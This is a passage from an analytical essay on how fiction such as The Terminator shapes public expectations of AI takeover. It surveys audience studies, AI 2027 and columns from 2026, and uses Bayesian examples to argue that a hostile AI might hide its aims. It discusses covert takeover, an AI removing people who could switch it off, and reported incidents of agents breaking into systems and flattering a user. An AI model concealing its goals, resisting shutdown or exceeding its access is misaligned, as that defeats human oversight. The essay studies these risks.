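*The Terminator* cost $6.4 million and took more than $78 million at the box office. The BFI values the franchise that followed at £3 billion. It includes five film sequels and, according to Bangor University, a television series, comics, video games and theme park rides. Each new instalment has to be recognisable to people who liked the last one, so Skynet's war returns even after the heroes have prevented it.

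*The Matrix* and *WALL-E* were both hits, so the success of one franchise doesn't show that audiences would reject a quieter takeover. Repetition can also stop working. White recalls in *James Cameron Says He's Had 'Discussions' About Another Terminator Movie* that *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) flopped. Cameron said that if he made another one, it would be "much more about the AI side of it than bad robots gone crazy". He later told CNN, in remarks reported by Popverse, that he was struggling to write it. "I don't know what to say that won't be overtaken by real events," he said.

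*Invasion of the Body Snatchers* is better evidence of commercial pressure. Its director, Don Siegel, wanted to end with the doctor running through traffic and shouting warnings that nobody believes. The studio thought this was too bleak and added scenes at the beginning and end. In the released version, another doctor finally believes him and the authorities call the FBI. The added scenes let people recognize the threat just in time, which might never have happened in Siegel's version. A 1978 remake ended with the aliens winning and was also a success, so the studio may have been too cautious about what audiences would accept.

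Journalists also reuse familiar images. Eden complained in 2016 that popular articles about AI kept using pictures of Schwarzenegger's cyborg from *The Terminator*. In *James Cameron tried to warn us*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) write that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for the day in July 2026 when news spread that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They say that nothing like Skynet is imminent, and despite their headline they doubt that Cameron meant the film as a warning.

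Commercial pressure is a better explanation for why a successful image lasts than for where it came from. Čapek had no franchise to protect, and Cameron was an almost unknown director trying to get a low-budget film made.

### When experts write stories

Experts who write their scenarios as stories face some of the same pressures as novelists and film-makers. They have to decide what happens next and when, whereas an academic argument can leave the dates open.

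AI 2027 deals with this by dating almost every event to a month. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write it, explained the choice of year in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. While the team was working, Kokotajlo's median date for an explosive acceleration in AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members expected it later still. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely single year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning it is faster than roughly four out of five of the futures they expected.

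He says that he was excited to present "a concrete scenario at all", and hoped it would make a short timeline feel plausible or get critics to say specifically where they disagreed. He doesn't say that the team preferred vividness to likelihood. A range of dates from 2027 to the 2030s would have represented the team's views better, but would have been hard to turn into a story.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's opinions, calls the AI 2027 scenario "unrealistically smooth". The scenario's team built it by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Real events include wars, scandals and strange laws, and more of these would delay AI than speed it up. But any particular war or scandal is unlikely, so adding one would make the story less probable, even though it would feel more realistic.

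Writers can choose the most plausible event at every point and still end up with a story that probably won't happen. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. That may still make it more likely than any other story of the same length.

The MIRI researcher also objects to the way AI 2027 describes governments noticing AI, as in its heading "China Wakes Up". Societies rarely change their minds that suddenly, and usually only after a big event. Even after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, most people concluded only that AI was probably important. AI 2027 also turns competing American companies into one leading company, OpenBrain, although the researcher thinks the real ones were closely matched. The researcher understands why the team did this and praises the drama of the writing.

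A single company and a sudden awakening make events easier to follow. They are small examples of Aristotle's unity and recognition, in a scenario mainly about an AI that nobody recognises as an enemy in time. Yudkowsky and Soares also adjusted their story for readers by choosing a slow takeover that people could understand over a faster one they considered just as plausible.

In these two cases, storytelling seems to have favoured an AI with a name and a plan, a small cast of companies and officials, and a disaster at the end, but it didn't lead the experts to an early open attack. A covert onset can provide all of these elements, while a gradual loss of control doesn't provide them by itself. Christiano's account of gradual loss has no named characters or dates, and Kulveit and colleagues wrote theirs as an academic argument. But Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, reaches a climax when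 the power fails on three continents.

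## What studies show about fiction and beliefs about AI

An interviewer asked a student in Budapest to imagine a very negative future with AI and robots. He described a film whose title he couldn't remember, "when everything is in flames, and you're running away". He said humans would fight a civil war against robots and might end up living under a robot dictatorship.

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23, 30 of them in 2021–22, before ChatGPT's release, and 30 in 2024–25. None was studying science or engineering, and only 15 liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting. For many, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. Eight students said that science fiction hadn't influenced them, though seven of them mentioned it.

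### Imagining a war and expecting one

Vicsek and Pinter distinguish between imagination, what people can picture whether or not they think it likely, and expectation, what they think will probably happen. The interviewers first asked the students to describe a good and a bad future without worrying about likelihood, and in another part of the interview asked what they thought would really happen.

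Most students who pictured a robot war didn't predict one. They thought films took a real problem and exaggerated it, and they typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic, and only six called it entirely unrealistic. One student said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection didn't think things would turn out that way.

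These interviews are good evidence against the simple idea that people watch *The Terminator* and then expect it to happen. They are weaker evidence about whether people expect warning of an AI takeover, because someone can think one very unlikely and still assume it would start with an open attack. Neither of the interviewers' questions covered that assumption.

The students' images also don't show how the trouble would start. A city in flames could follow an open ultimatum or, as in *Terminator 3*, an attack that the AI had prepared in secret. Some students imagined a gradual loss of control instead, and for one of them this picture also came from film. She feared that robots would do everything and people would no longer be useful, and she compared this to *WALL-E*.

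By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they relied less on films when they talked about the future. They worried more about misinformation and lost jobs. Some thought AI's new fluency made the films more believable, while others thought using AI showed how exaggerated the films were.

Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that sixty students at universities in one city can't represent the public. Asking interviewees to describe a very negative future also encourages them to think of disaster films. The interviews can show what kinds of futures people are able to picture, but not how often they think of them in ordinary life.

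### How often people think of a takeover

People mention AI takeovers far less often when asked a more neutral question. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". 56 people, or 3%, mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world, and 35 named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Many answers were a word or a short phrase, so people may have had more in mind than they wrote down. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so its figures may be out of date.

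Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, surveyed 1,222 Americans in the same spring. Given a list of images of AI from entertainment, 647 people chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots, the two most common answers. But only 228 people, or 19%, ticked "take over the world" when asked what AI can do, while 624 ticked "replace human jobs". The Budapest students showed a similar gap between what they imagined and what they expected, though "can" is ambiguous here. Some respondents may have been thinking about the AI of 2020 and others about any AI that people might ever build.

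Nader and colleagues also found that people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. Among people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically, 24% thought a takeover was possible, compared with 19% of those who thought it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but given the group sizes in their table, a gap that size could easily arise by chance. Even a real gap wouldn't show that films had caused the belief, since people who already fear a takeover may find films about one more convincing.

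Before the survey, the same researchers showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. Only one participant thought such a doomsday scenario was realistic, but expected it to look nothing like the film. This participant thought it more likely that an AI brilliant in one way and stupid in another would destroy the world by accident while trying to "optimize some product".

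### Whether films change opinions

Surveys like these can't separate the effect of films from the tastes of the people who watch them. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tried to separate the two in *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?* (2018), an experiment on opinions about autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and critics accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten people.

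Young and Carpenter, writing on the political science website Good Authority, report that they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. The researchers also varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". Neither the reminder nor the phrase had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the phrase made no difference to people's opposition, and she concluded that people fear such weapons because the weapons themselves are frightening.

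Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. The most devoted fans were even more opposed if they answered the questions about films first. The order of the questions was random, so this suggests that remembering the films affected their opinions. However, the study only reminded people of films and didn't show them any. People can also oppose autonomous weapons for reasons unrelated to an AI takeover, such as a belief that only humans should decide to kill.

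Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) used pictures instead in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Their experiment was part of the March 2020 survey in which 35 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Some participants saw the Skynet logo, a Terminator robot and Ultron, the villain of a 2015 Marvel film. Others saw products such as Amazon's Alexa, friendly robots or no picture at all. The researchers also varied the text. Some people read that AI could improve lives, and others read that it "could spell the end of humanity". Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, and the researchers combined their answers into a score from 0 to 4.

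The frightening pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they seemed to have a slight effect in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw Skynet and Ultron and read the warning, and highest (2.70) among people who saw Alexa and Siri and read about AI's benefits. Perhaps a picture of a Terminator affects what people think about real AI only when they are also given an argument.

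Brewer and colleagues re-interviewed 1,205 of the same people about six months later. Overall, people who watched a lot of science fiction had not become more or less supportive of AI than other people. Among people who regularly followed technology news, science fiction fans became more supportive than those who didn't watch it. Fans who often talked about technology with friends and family became less supportive than fans who never did. The researchers suggest that the news, which was mostly positive about AI, made the menacing films seem far-fetched, while conversation may have kept the frightening stories in people's minds. Combining science fiction viewing with news or conversation explained less than one extra percentage point of the variation in people's attitudes, so these findings are minor.

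These weak results could mean that films have little influence, or that they have already influenced nearly everyone. One of the Budapest students said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If people absorb the story from jokes and conversation, comparing viewers with non-viewers will miss any influence the two groups share. Showing Skynet's logo may also have little effect on someone who has known about killer robots since childhood.

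Most of these researchers also measured support for AI or for a type of weapon, so they may have missed fiction's influence. People could learn from a film what an AI takeover looks like without becoming any more opposed to AI.

Fiction can make people feel they understand a technology better without making them more willing to use it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues had 56 students watch one of two feature films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, is about a man who says he has invented a time machine. Students who saw the robot film felt they had a clearer idea of how robots might help elderly people, scoring about one point higher on a five-point scale than the other group. The difference was almost as large two weeks later. But on average they were no more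 willing to use such a robot.

The researchers argue for an indirect effect, in which a clearer idea of the robot makes people feel closer to it and therefore more willing to use it. The sample was small, and other influences could have cancelled this effect out. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a hostile AI. If the result held for a hostile AI, viewers of *The Terminator* would have a clearer idea of how machines might attack, but their support for AI research would not particularly change.

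Fiction can also affect attitudes that researchers might not think to measure. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, although such stories are popularly thought to make people cynical about politics.

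### Warnings outside fiction

News articles and essays make literal claims about the world, so they might change beliefs more than films do. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how news headlines affect beliefs about AI in three experiments with 10,800 participants. The participants were in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about present harms such as discrimination, and others read about AI's benefits.

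The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. This is strong evidence against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs. But a person could become more worried about extinction without learning what the early stages of a takeover would look like.

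Longer texts can also change some opinions quickly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI as though it were human affects readers' opinions. Critics say that phrases such as "how they think" give readers false ideas about AI systems. The researchers recruited Americans online and gave most of them seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI, in either human-like or plainer language. They analysed answers from 815 people who passed a reading test. The choice of language had little or no immediate effect on most of the opinions they measured.

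A separate group of 97 people read articles about the dangers of AI, one of which compared its possible power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues found that the data fit a real change about 147,000 times better than no change for the effect on society, and 37 times better for safety testing. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence.

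The researchers couldn't tell whether the articles about danger changed people's views on losing control of AI, the topic closest to a takeover. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as one saying that humans may become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. To avoid repetition, they used different statements before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to interpret. The result on safety testing has the same problem, but the one on AI's effect on society doesn't, because that question stayed the same.

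Changing a belief is also different from getting people to act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* presents the same work and describes a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were more interested in finding effective messages than in measuring what people believe.

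### A sudden film about a slow danger

Climate change is a useful comparison because it is mostly gradual, but a famous film depicted it as sudden. In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a change in ocean currents brings on a new ice age within days. Tidal waves flood New York, which then freezes.

For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed Americans around the time the climate disaster film was released. People who had seen it were more worried about global warming than people who hadn't, and thought various harmful effects were more likely. They were also more likely to picture the climate as stable up to a threshold and then changing abruptly. This is the closest evidence that a sudden disaster on screen can affect how people expect a real danger to unfold, as well as how much they fear it.

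People chose whether to see the film, so some of these differences may have existed beforehand. The idea of a climate threshold also has some scientific basis. Climate scientists take abrupt changes seriously, though they don't expect them to happen as quickly as in the film.

In *Does Tomorrow Ever Come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues questioned British cinema audiences before and after they saw the film. Viewers came out more concerned about climate change and keener to act on it, but they thought it less likely to cause extreme events. Many had trouble separating the science from the drama. Perhaps the film was so implausible that it made milder disasters seem implausible too. Similarly, a few of the Budapest students found films about AI so negative that they became more positive about AI.

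The two studies had conflicting results on whether the film made harmful effects seem more or less likely, and they differ in country, method and questions. Together they suggest that a film can raise concern without making the events it depicts more believable.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because people had heard a lot about climate change from scientists before they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Someone who wonders how an AI takeover would begin has no measurements or past cases, so a story may have more influence. Expecting a sudden disaster is also different from expecting a warning, since a viewer who came to believe from the film that the climate can change in a week might reasonably expect less warning than before.

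### What nobody has measured

Experts often assume that popular stories mislead the public. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that such stories distract people from what AI can currently do. One pointed out that a vivid description can make a risk easy to talk about even if it isn't the greatest risk. These opinions are informed, but they don't measure what the public believes.

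No published study seems to have asked members of the public how an AI takeover would begin, or whether they think they would notice in time. The claim that films lead people to expect a clear warning is therefore untested. It is plausible, since open attacks come easily to mind and people know about them even if they haven't seen the films. But in existing research, most people seem well aware that the films are exaggerated, which is a reason to doubt the claim.

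An experiment could test the claim fairly cheaply. Researchers would write one short story in three versions, all ending with people permanently losing control to AI. In one version, the AI announces its demands near the start, and people fight back and lose. In another, it hides its aims until nobody can stop it. In the last, officials and companies hand over one decision after another, and no AI plots to take over. The setting, characters and length would be as similar as possible, so that differences between the groups reading each version could be attributed to how the takeover begins. A fourth group would read a story without AI.

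The researchers would randomly assign people to the stories, then question them in a seemingly unrelated survey to make the purpose harder to guess. They would first ask people to describe in their own words how an AI takeover would begin and how most people would find out. Assistants who didn't know which story each person had read would sort these descriptions. More specific questions would come later in the survey, because a list of possible beginnings might suggest answers.

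| Question | What it measures | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| What is the first scene you picture when you think of an AI takeover? | Imagination | None by itself, since people can picture things they don't expect |
| How likely is an AI takeover in the next 50 years? | Expectation | None needed, because this could stay the same |
| If one happened, how likely is it that most people would realise while they could still stop it? | Expected warning | Higher answers after the open attack than after the story without AI |
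| An AI has run a country's power grid for ten years without trouble. How sure are you that it is safe? | Whether expected warning affects other judgements | More confidence after the open attack |

The third question matters most, and even people who think a takeover is impossible could answer it. The researchers should ask it again a few weeks later, as Appel and colleagues did with their questions about robots, because an effect that disappears by the next day would matter much less.

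The experiment would need many more people than the 56 who watched films in Appel and colleagues' study. Suppose everyone is asked how a takeover would begin, and an open attack is described by 50% of those who read the story without AI and 60% of those who read about an open attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or 1,560 altogether. If the difference were only five percentage points, they would need about 1,560 in each group.

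An experiment that had people read a story about an open attack, hidden preparation or gradual loss of control would measure the effect of one more story on people who already know many. It couldn't show what they would have believed if nobody had ever made *The Terminator*. If the open-attack story didn't change its readers' beliefs, they might already have expected an open attack. The hidden and gradual versions could show whether a less familiar story moves people away from that expectation.

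The answers from the group that read nothing about AI might be the most useful, because they would show what people already expect. If only a fifth of that group described an open attack, films can't have led many of them to expect one. If four-fifths did, films would be one possible cause, but people might also be generalising from wars and invasions. The researchers could check by asking the same people how a military coup or a large bank fraud would begin. Someone who expects those to be obvious from the start as well probably didn't get the idea from films about AI.

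The open-attack story could even lead some viewers to expect no warning. Some viewers of *Terminator 2* may remember the explosion and expect to see a real attack coming, while others may remember that hardly anyone in the film saw it coming and expect the same in real life.

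## How expecting an open attack changes what people infer

No AI has openly tried to take over the world. That may reassure someone who expects a takeover to begin with an open attack, but people who expect an AI to hide learn almost nothing from it.

### What the quiet is worth

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives how far evidence should shift a belief. The new odds that the belief is true equal the old odds multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, divided by how likely the evidence would be if it were false, so evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged.

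The numbers in this example are invented. Anna and Ben each think there is a 10% chance that a takeover is already under way, and neither has seen an open attack. Anna thinks there is a 90% chance that a takeover under way would have led to an open attack by now, while Ben thinks the chance is 5%. Both assume that there will be no attack if no takeover is under way. The table applies their views to 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 of which have a takeover under way.

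| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover under way, and it has shown itself | 90 | 5 |
| Takeover under way, but all is quiet | 10 | 95 |
| No takeover, and all is quiet | 900 | 900 |
| Chance of a takeover, given the quiet | 10 in 910, or about 1% | 95 in 995, or about 9.5% |

Anna's estimate falls from 10% to about 1%, and Ben's hardly changes. Both have seen the same news and done the arithmetic correctly. They differ only in how visible they think a takeover would be.

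Anna may have good reasons for her 90%. She might share Ben Goertzel's view that an AI with bad values would give itself away early. But if she got the figure from films, she is relying on writers who made takeovers visible because their plots needed it. The convention could lead people into this reasoning error, though nobody has measured how many make it.

Most people probably have no firm view on how a takeover would begin. Suppose Clara also starts at 10% but thinks open and hidden takeovers are equally likely, and uses Anna's figure for the open kind and Ben's for the hidden kind. The quiet lowers her estimate to about 5.5%. She should also now worry mainly about a hidden takeover, because if a takeover is under way, the chance that it is hidden has risen from 50% to about 90%. More quiet won't reassure her much, since her estimate would still be about 5% even if she could rule out an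 open takeover completely. The characters in AI 2027 overlook this and grow more trusting with every quiet week.

The absence of attacks today is evidence about whether a takeover has begun, but it is much weaker evidence about whether one will begin in ten years, when the AI will be different. Expecting an open attack also affects how people prepare. If a takeover had a 90% chance of being noticed in time, it might be sensible to put off expensive precautions until something happened. If the chance were 5%, waiting would fail 19 times out of 20.

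The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that US congressman Ted Lieu helped introduce, would require companies to build a shutdown mechanism into their AI systems. A Washington Examiner opinion piece against the bill, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), says the idea was inspired by science fiction scenarios like one in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control while planes are in the air, starts attacking the electricity grid and changes the passwords on its own servers. Everyone in that scenario would know when to press the switch. A switch could also stop an AI preparing a takeover in secret, but only after someone had discovered the plan by other means and persuaded the people in charge to give up a system they relied on.

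Experts who disagree about AI risk seem to differ in much the same way as Anna and Ben. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about current facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree about the present state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

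Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated. "It would have shown itself by now" is the kind of claim people leave out, so two people could argue for hours without noticing that they disagree about it. But the researchers didn't look for this claim, and podcast guests may not argue the way the public does.

### Stories as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the use of films in debates about AI in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He wrote that people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time when advanced AI came up. None of them claimed that the stories were true, so their mistake wasn't obvious.

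One of Yudkowsky's answers is that a novelist has to choose one possibility, whereas a forecaster can give three and a probability for each. He illustrates this with a parody in which a hero creeps through an alien spaceship carrying a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Writers also choose with an audience in mind. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom, who suggested in 2002 that humanity's sudden extinction without warning might be much more probable than a victory over robot warriors, but "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

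A story also combines many details, so someone who asks whether AI will put us all in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one very specific future from an enormous number. Yudkowsky compares this to jumping to a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to single it out as worth considering. Each bit halves the possibilities, so 98 bits would reduce 2¹⁰⁰ of them to four. He uses the figures to illustrate that most of the work is in finding those few possibilities. People who debate whether the film will come true skip that work. They also focus on who would win the war, when there might not be one.

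He noticed that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. "The movie is not believed, but it is cognitively available", he wrote, meaning that it comes easily to mind. People who ask whether smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator* seem to him to be asking about something that happened on another planet. He once caught himself doing the same when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, before remembering that the character didn't exist.

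Anna may be making this mistake. Her 90% could come from Skynet even if she doesn't believe in it. If every example that comes to mind has an obvious beginning, she may not think of a takeover without one.

The psychology behind the essay is weaker than its logic. Yudkowsky reasoned that if a glimpse of a single word can shift people's judgement, a two-hour film could do far more damage. Researchers have since failed to replicate many of the more dramatic findings of that kind, and have measured mostly small effects of science fiction on attitudes to AI.

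His argument also leaves some use for stories. He grants that Vinge's choices are some evidence of what Vinge expected, after accounting for the needs of the plot. A story can also bring a real possibility to someone's attention, which he says is the hard part. Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" gives no reason to think that AI will secretly ease its opponents out of positions of influence, but a reader could get the idea from it and then look for reasons elsewhere.

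It would be just as mistaken to think that something can't happen because it happened in a film. A blog post, *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein*, comes close to this when it links fears about AI to a minor Arthur C. Clarke story published in *Playboy* in 1965. The post describes a tradition in which a sufficiently complex system spontaneously becomes superintelligent and acquires human traits such as vengefulness and a need to dominate. That is a fair criticism of anyone who assumes AI will be vengeful. But Bostrom's argument for a treacherous turn doesn't assume vengefulness, and its strength doesn't depend on Clarke's story.

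AI 2027 and the Sable scenario are also stories, so the same caution applies to them. Their writers were trying to say what could happen, which gives their choices more weight than a screenwriter's. But a reader who moved from Anna's 90% to Ben's 5% just because AI 2027 was gripping would still be treating fiction as evidence. A better reason to move is the argument that an AI with hostile aims would gain by hiding them, because a reader can examine the assumptions behind it.

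Real experience can narrow people's expectations too. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites 1962 research on why people who live on flood plains don't buy insurance, even when governments subsidise it heavily. They seemed to be "prisoners of their experience", and flood protection managers worried only about losses up to the size of recent floods. In *Making History Available*, Yudkowsky calls it an error to be moved too little by real history, the reverse of being moved too much by fiction. AI takeover has no history, so people have little except stories and loose comparisons to go on.

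### The dispute over *The Terminator*

People who worry about AI takeover have long disagreed about whether to compare it to *The Terminator*, and many reject the comparison. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper called it ridiculous to imagine that robots would "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and come after us with guns, and said such films had damaged work on AI risk. Yudkowsky complained in 2018 about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

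In 2022 a writer using the name skluug defended the comparison with *The Terminator* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good. In this view, the worry about AI is that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals, which is also what happens in the film. The objection about hatred also gets the film wrong, since Skynet decides on extermination because it "saw all people as a threat". An AI with almost any goal might have the same reason to remove people who could switch it off, an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence.

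skluug accepts that the time travel is silly and that Skynet isn't especially clever, since people manage to fight it on fairly equal terms. But that would make the real danger "worse than Terminator", not unlike it. There is also a practical argument. If an expert says that the danger is nothing like the film and then describes machines killing everyone, listeners may suspect that they have misunderstood or that the expert is hiding something.

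Matthew Yglesias agrees in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He points out that the part of the story about AI risk happens almost entirely off screen and has little to do with Arnold Schwarzenegger's android. He also thinks the series is right about politics. Sarah Connor tries to prevent the disaster by destroying one company's research, but the third film shows that this only delayed it. Yglesias finds this realistic because armed forces that fear falling behind their rivals will keep trying to build such systems.

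Critics replied that the comparison's effect depends on the audience. Engineers and government officials, whose help matters most, tend to pride themselves on being practical and may dismiss anyone whose worry seems to come from a film. Others objected that people remember the robots, since the films show hours of humans winning physical fights against machines and explain Skynet in a few lines. Viewers may conclude that the danger lies in android soldiers rather than in the intelligence controlling them, or that humans would get the chance to fight a war.

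Neither side had much evidence about how audiences react. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped win political support for tracking asteroids. But Ord also mentioned that people had recently seen a comet hit Jupiter, and he wasn't optimistic about repeating the success with other risks. Yglesias argues that if complacent AI researchers find films about AI takeovers annoying, worried ones should embrace them. This doesn't follow, because the films could annoy complacent researchers by being wrong.

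The dispute is mostly about why an AI would turn on people and whether anyone will take the idea seriously, and much less about how a takeover would begin. Someone who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* might want to know whether an AI could try to kill people without hating them, and "yes" is a reasonable answer. The same answer would mislead someone who wanted to know how people would find out that an AI had turned on them, especially if all they remember of the film is the war. A better reply might be that Skynet's motive is realistic, but a cleverer AI would probably have hidden it for longer.

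### The columns of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026) in *Fortune*. A current Anthropic employee then put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Several newspaper columnists responded, and some referred to *The Terminator*.

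Rich Lowry, the editor of the conservative magazine *National Review*, began *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026) with Skynet. He argued that such scenarios are implausible partly because people have seen how the film ends and are "unlikely to be foolish enough" to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He also couldn't see how an AI would kill everyone, since it would have to do something physical, such as launching missiles, building robots or releasing a virus. If it had no physical means to act, people could presumably unplug it. He accepted that criminals might misuse AI and that nuclear weapons and biological laboratories would need better protection. But he thought a deal with China to slow down would be impossible to trust, and that America would need AI to defend itself against other people's AI.

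The argument about the film is partly right. A famous story can help people recognize a bad idea at once, and a general who proposed putting AI in charge of the missiles would quickly be reminded of Skynet. But this protects people only against the mistake in the story. If giving AI control of nuclear weapons accounted for a fifth of someone's 10% estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, ruling it out would still leave 8%. Officials could keep the missiles under human control but still hand over factories, drones and military planning to an AI that had done well so far, as they do in AI 2027.

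Lowry's question about physical means is better, and Jake Steckler has asked it in more detail. But somebody has to want to unplug an AI, and people who trust it may see no reason to. Lowry mentions in passing that Skynet attacked because people tried to deactivate it, so even the film he uses to reassure readers gives reason to doubt that unplugging an AI would be an easy solution.

Four days later Steven Greenhut drew on the same films in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren’t coming for us yet, so chill over AI* (2026), which first appeared in the *Orange County Register*. R Street is an American free-market think tank. Greenhut is more worried than his title suggests. He found his conversations with an AI agent "downright creepy", because it flattered him, turned harsh when he asked it to stop, and refused to correct a mistake about a book even after he said he had written the book.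 He reports that a British research group counted 1,664 incidents of lost control in 2026, and compares its findings to the scene "right before Skynet becomes self-aware".

He mainly argues that governments can't do much about it. Legislators struggle to modernise the computers that handle driving licences, so they have little hope of controlling systems that even the developers don't understand. He thinks new laws would mostly produce lawsuits and protect big companies from smaller competitors. He may be right about regulation, but that doesn't show that the danger is small. Being unable to control these systems would normally be a reason to worry more.

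Lowry thinks people could presumably unplug a dangerous AI. Greenhut recalls that nobody could unplug Skynet in the films, because "there wasn't a single plug to pull". Both are reasonable conclusions to draw from the series, whose explanation of how Skynet works has changed, but neither is evidence about real AI. Whether people could switch off a real system depends on where its copies run, who controls the computers and what would stop working without it.

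Greenhut's comparison with the moment before Skynet wakes up also suggests that today's incidents are a prelude to the real event. That may be true, but a reader who expects such an event will keep watching for the moment when the machines turn against people, and could miss a gradual loss of control that has no such moment. The title similarly measures the danger by whether Terminators have arrived.

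Thomas (2026), in *Will AI cause Doomsday?*, compares warnings about AI to earlier, failed predictions of the end of the world. Those failures are a good reason to distrust people who predict doom on weak grounds, but they are a poor guide to how often doom happens, because nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction.

### Seeing plots in ordinary faults

Familiar stories could also make people too alarmed by computer faults. In a film, a machine that malfunctions early on is seldom just broken, because a writer has little reason to include a fault that doesn't affect the plot, but real computers often fail for mundane reasons.

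Suppose an AI breaks into a computer it was supposed to leave alone. Ben, starting again at 10%, thinks there would be a 60% chance of such an incident if a takeover were under way. If he thinks badly designed tests and ordinary training faults would cause one 40% of the time even without a takeover, his estimate should rise only to about 14%. If he thinks they would cause one 5% of the time, it should rise to about 57%. Someone who knows misbehaving machines mainly from films may well choose a figure closer to 5%.

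Michael Hiltzik, a newspaper columnist, thinks something like this happened in 2026. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), he traces the panic partly to episodes in which AI systems "seemed to have developed minds of their own", and tells readers to worry about the humans behind them instead. The word "seemed" is usefully cautious, but an AI can be dangerously misaligned without having a plan to take over. For example, it would have been a bad idea to put the agent that went to the wrong place for its coin in charge of anything important, even though it had no such plan.

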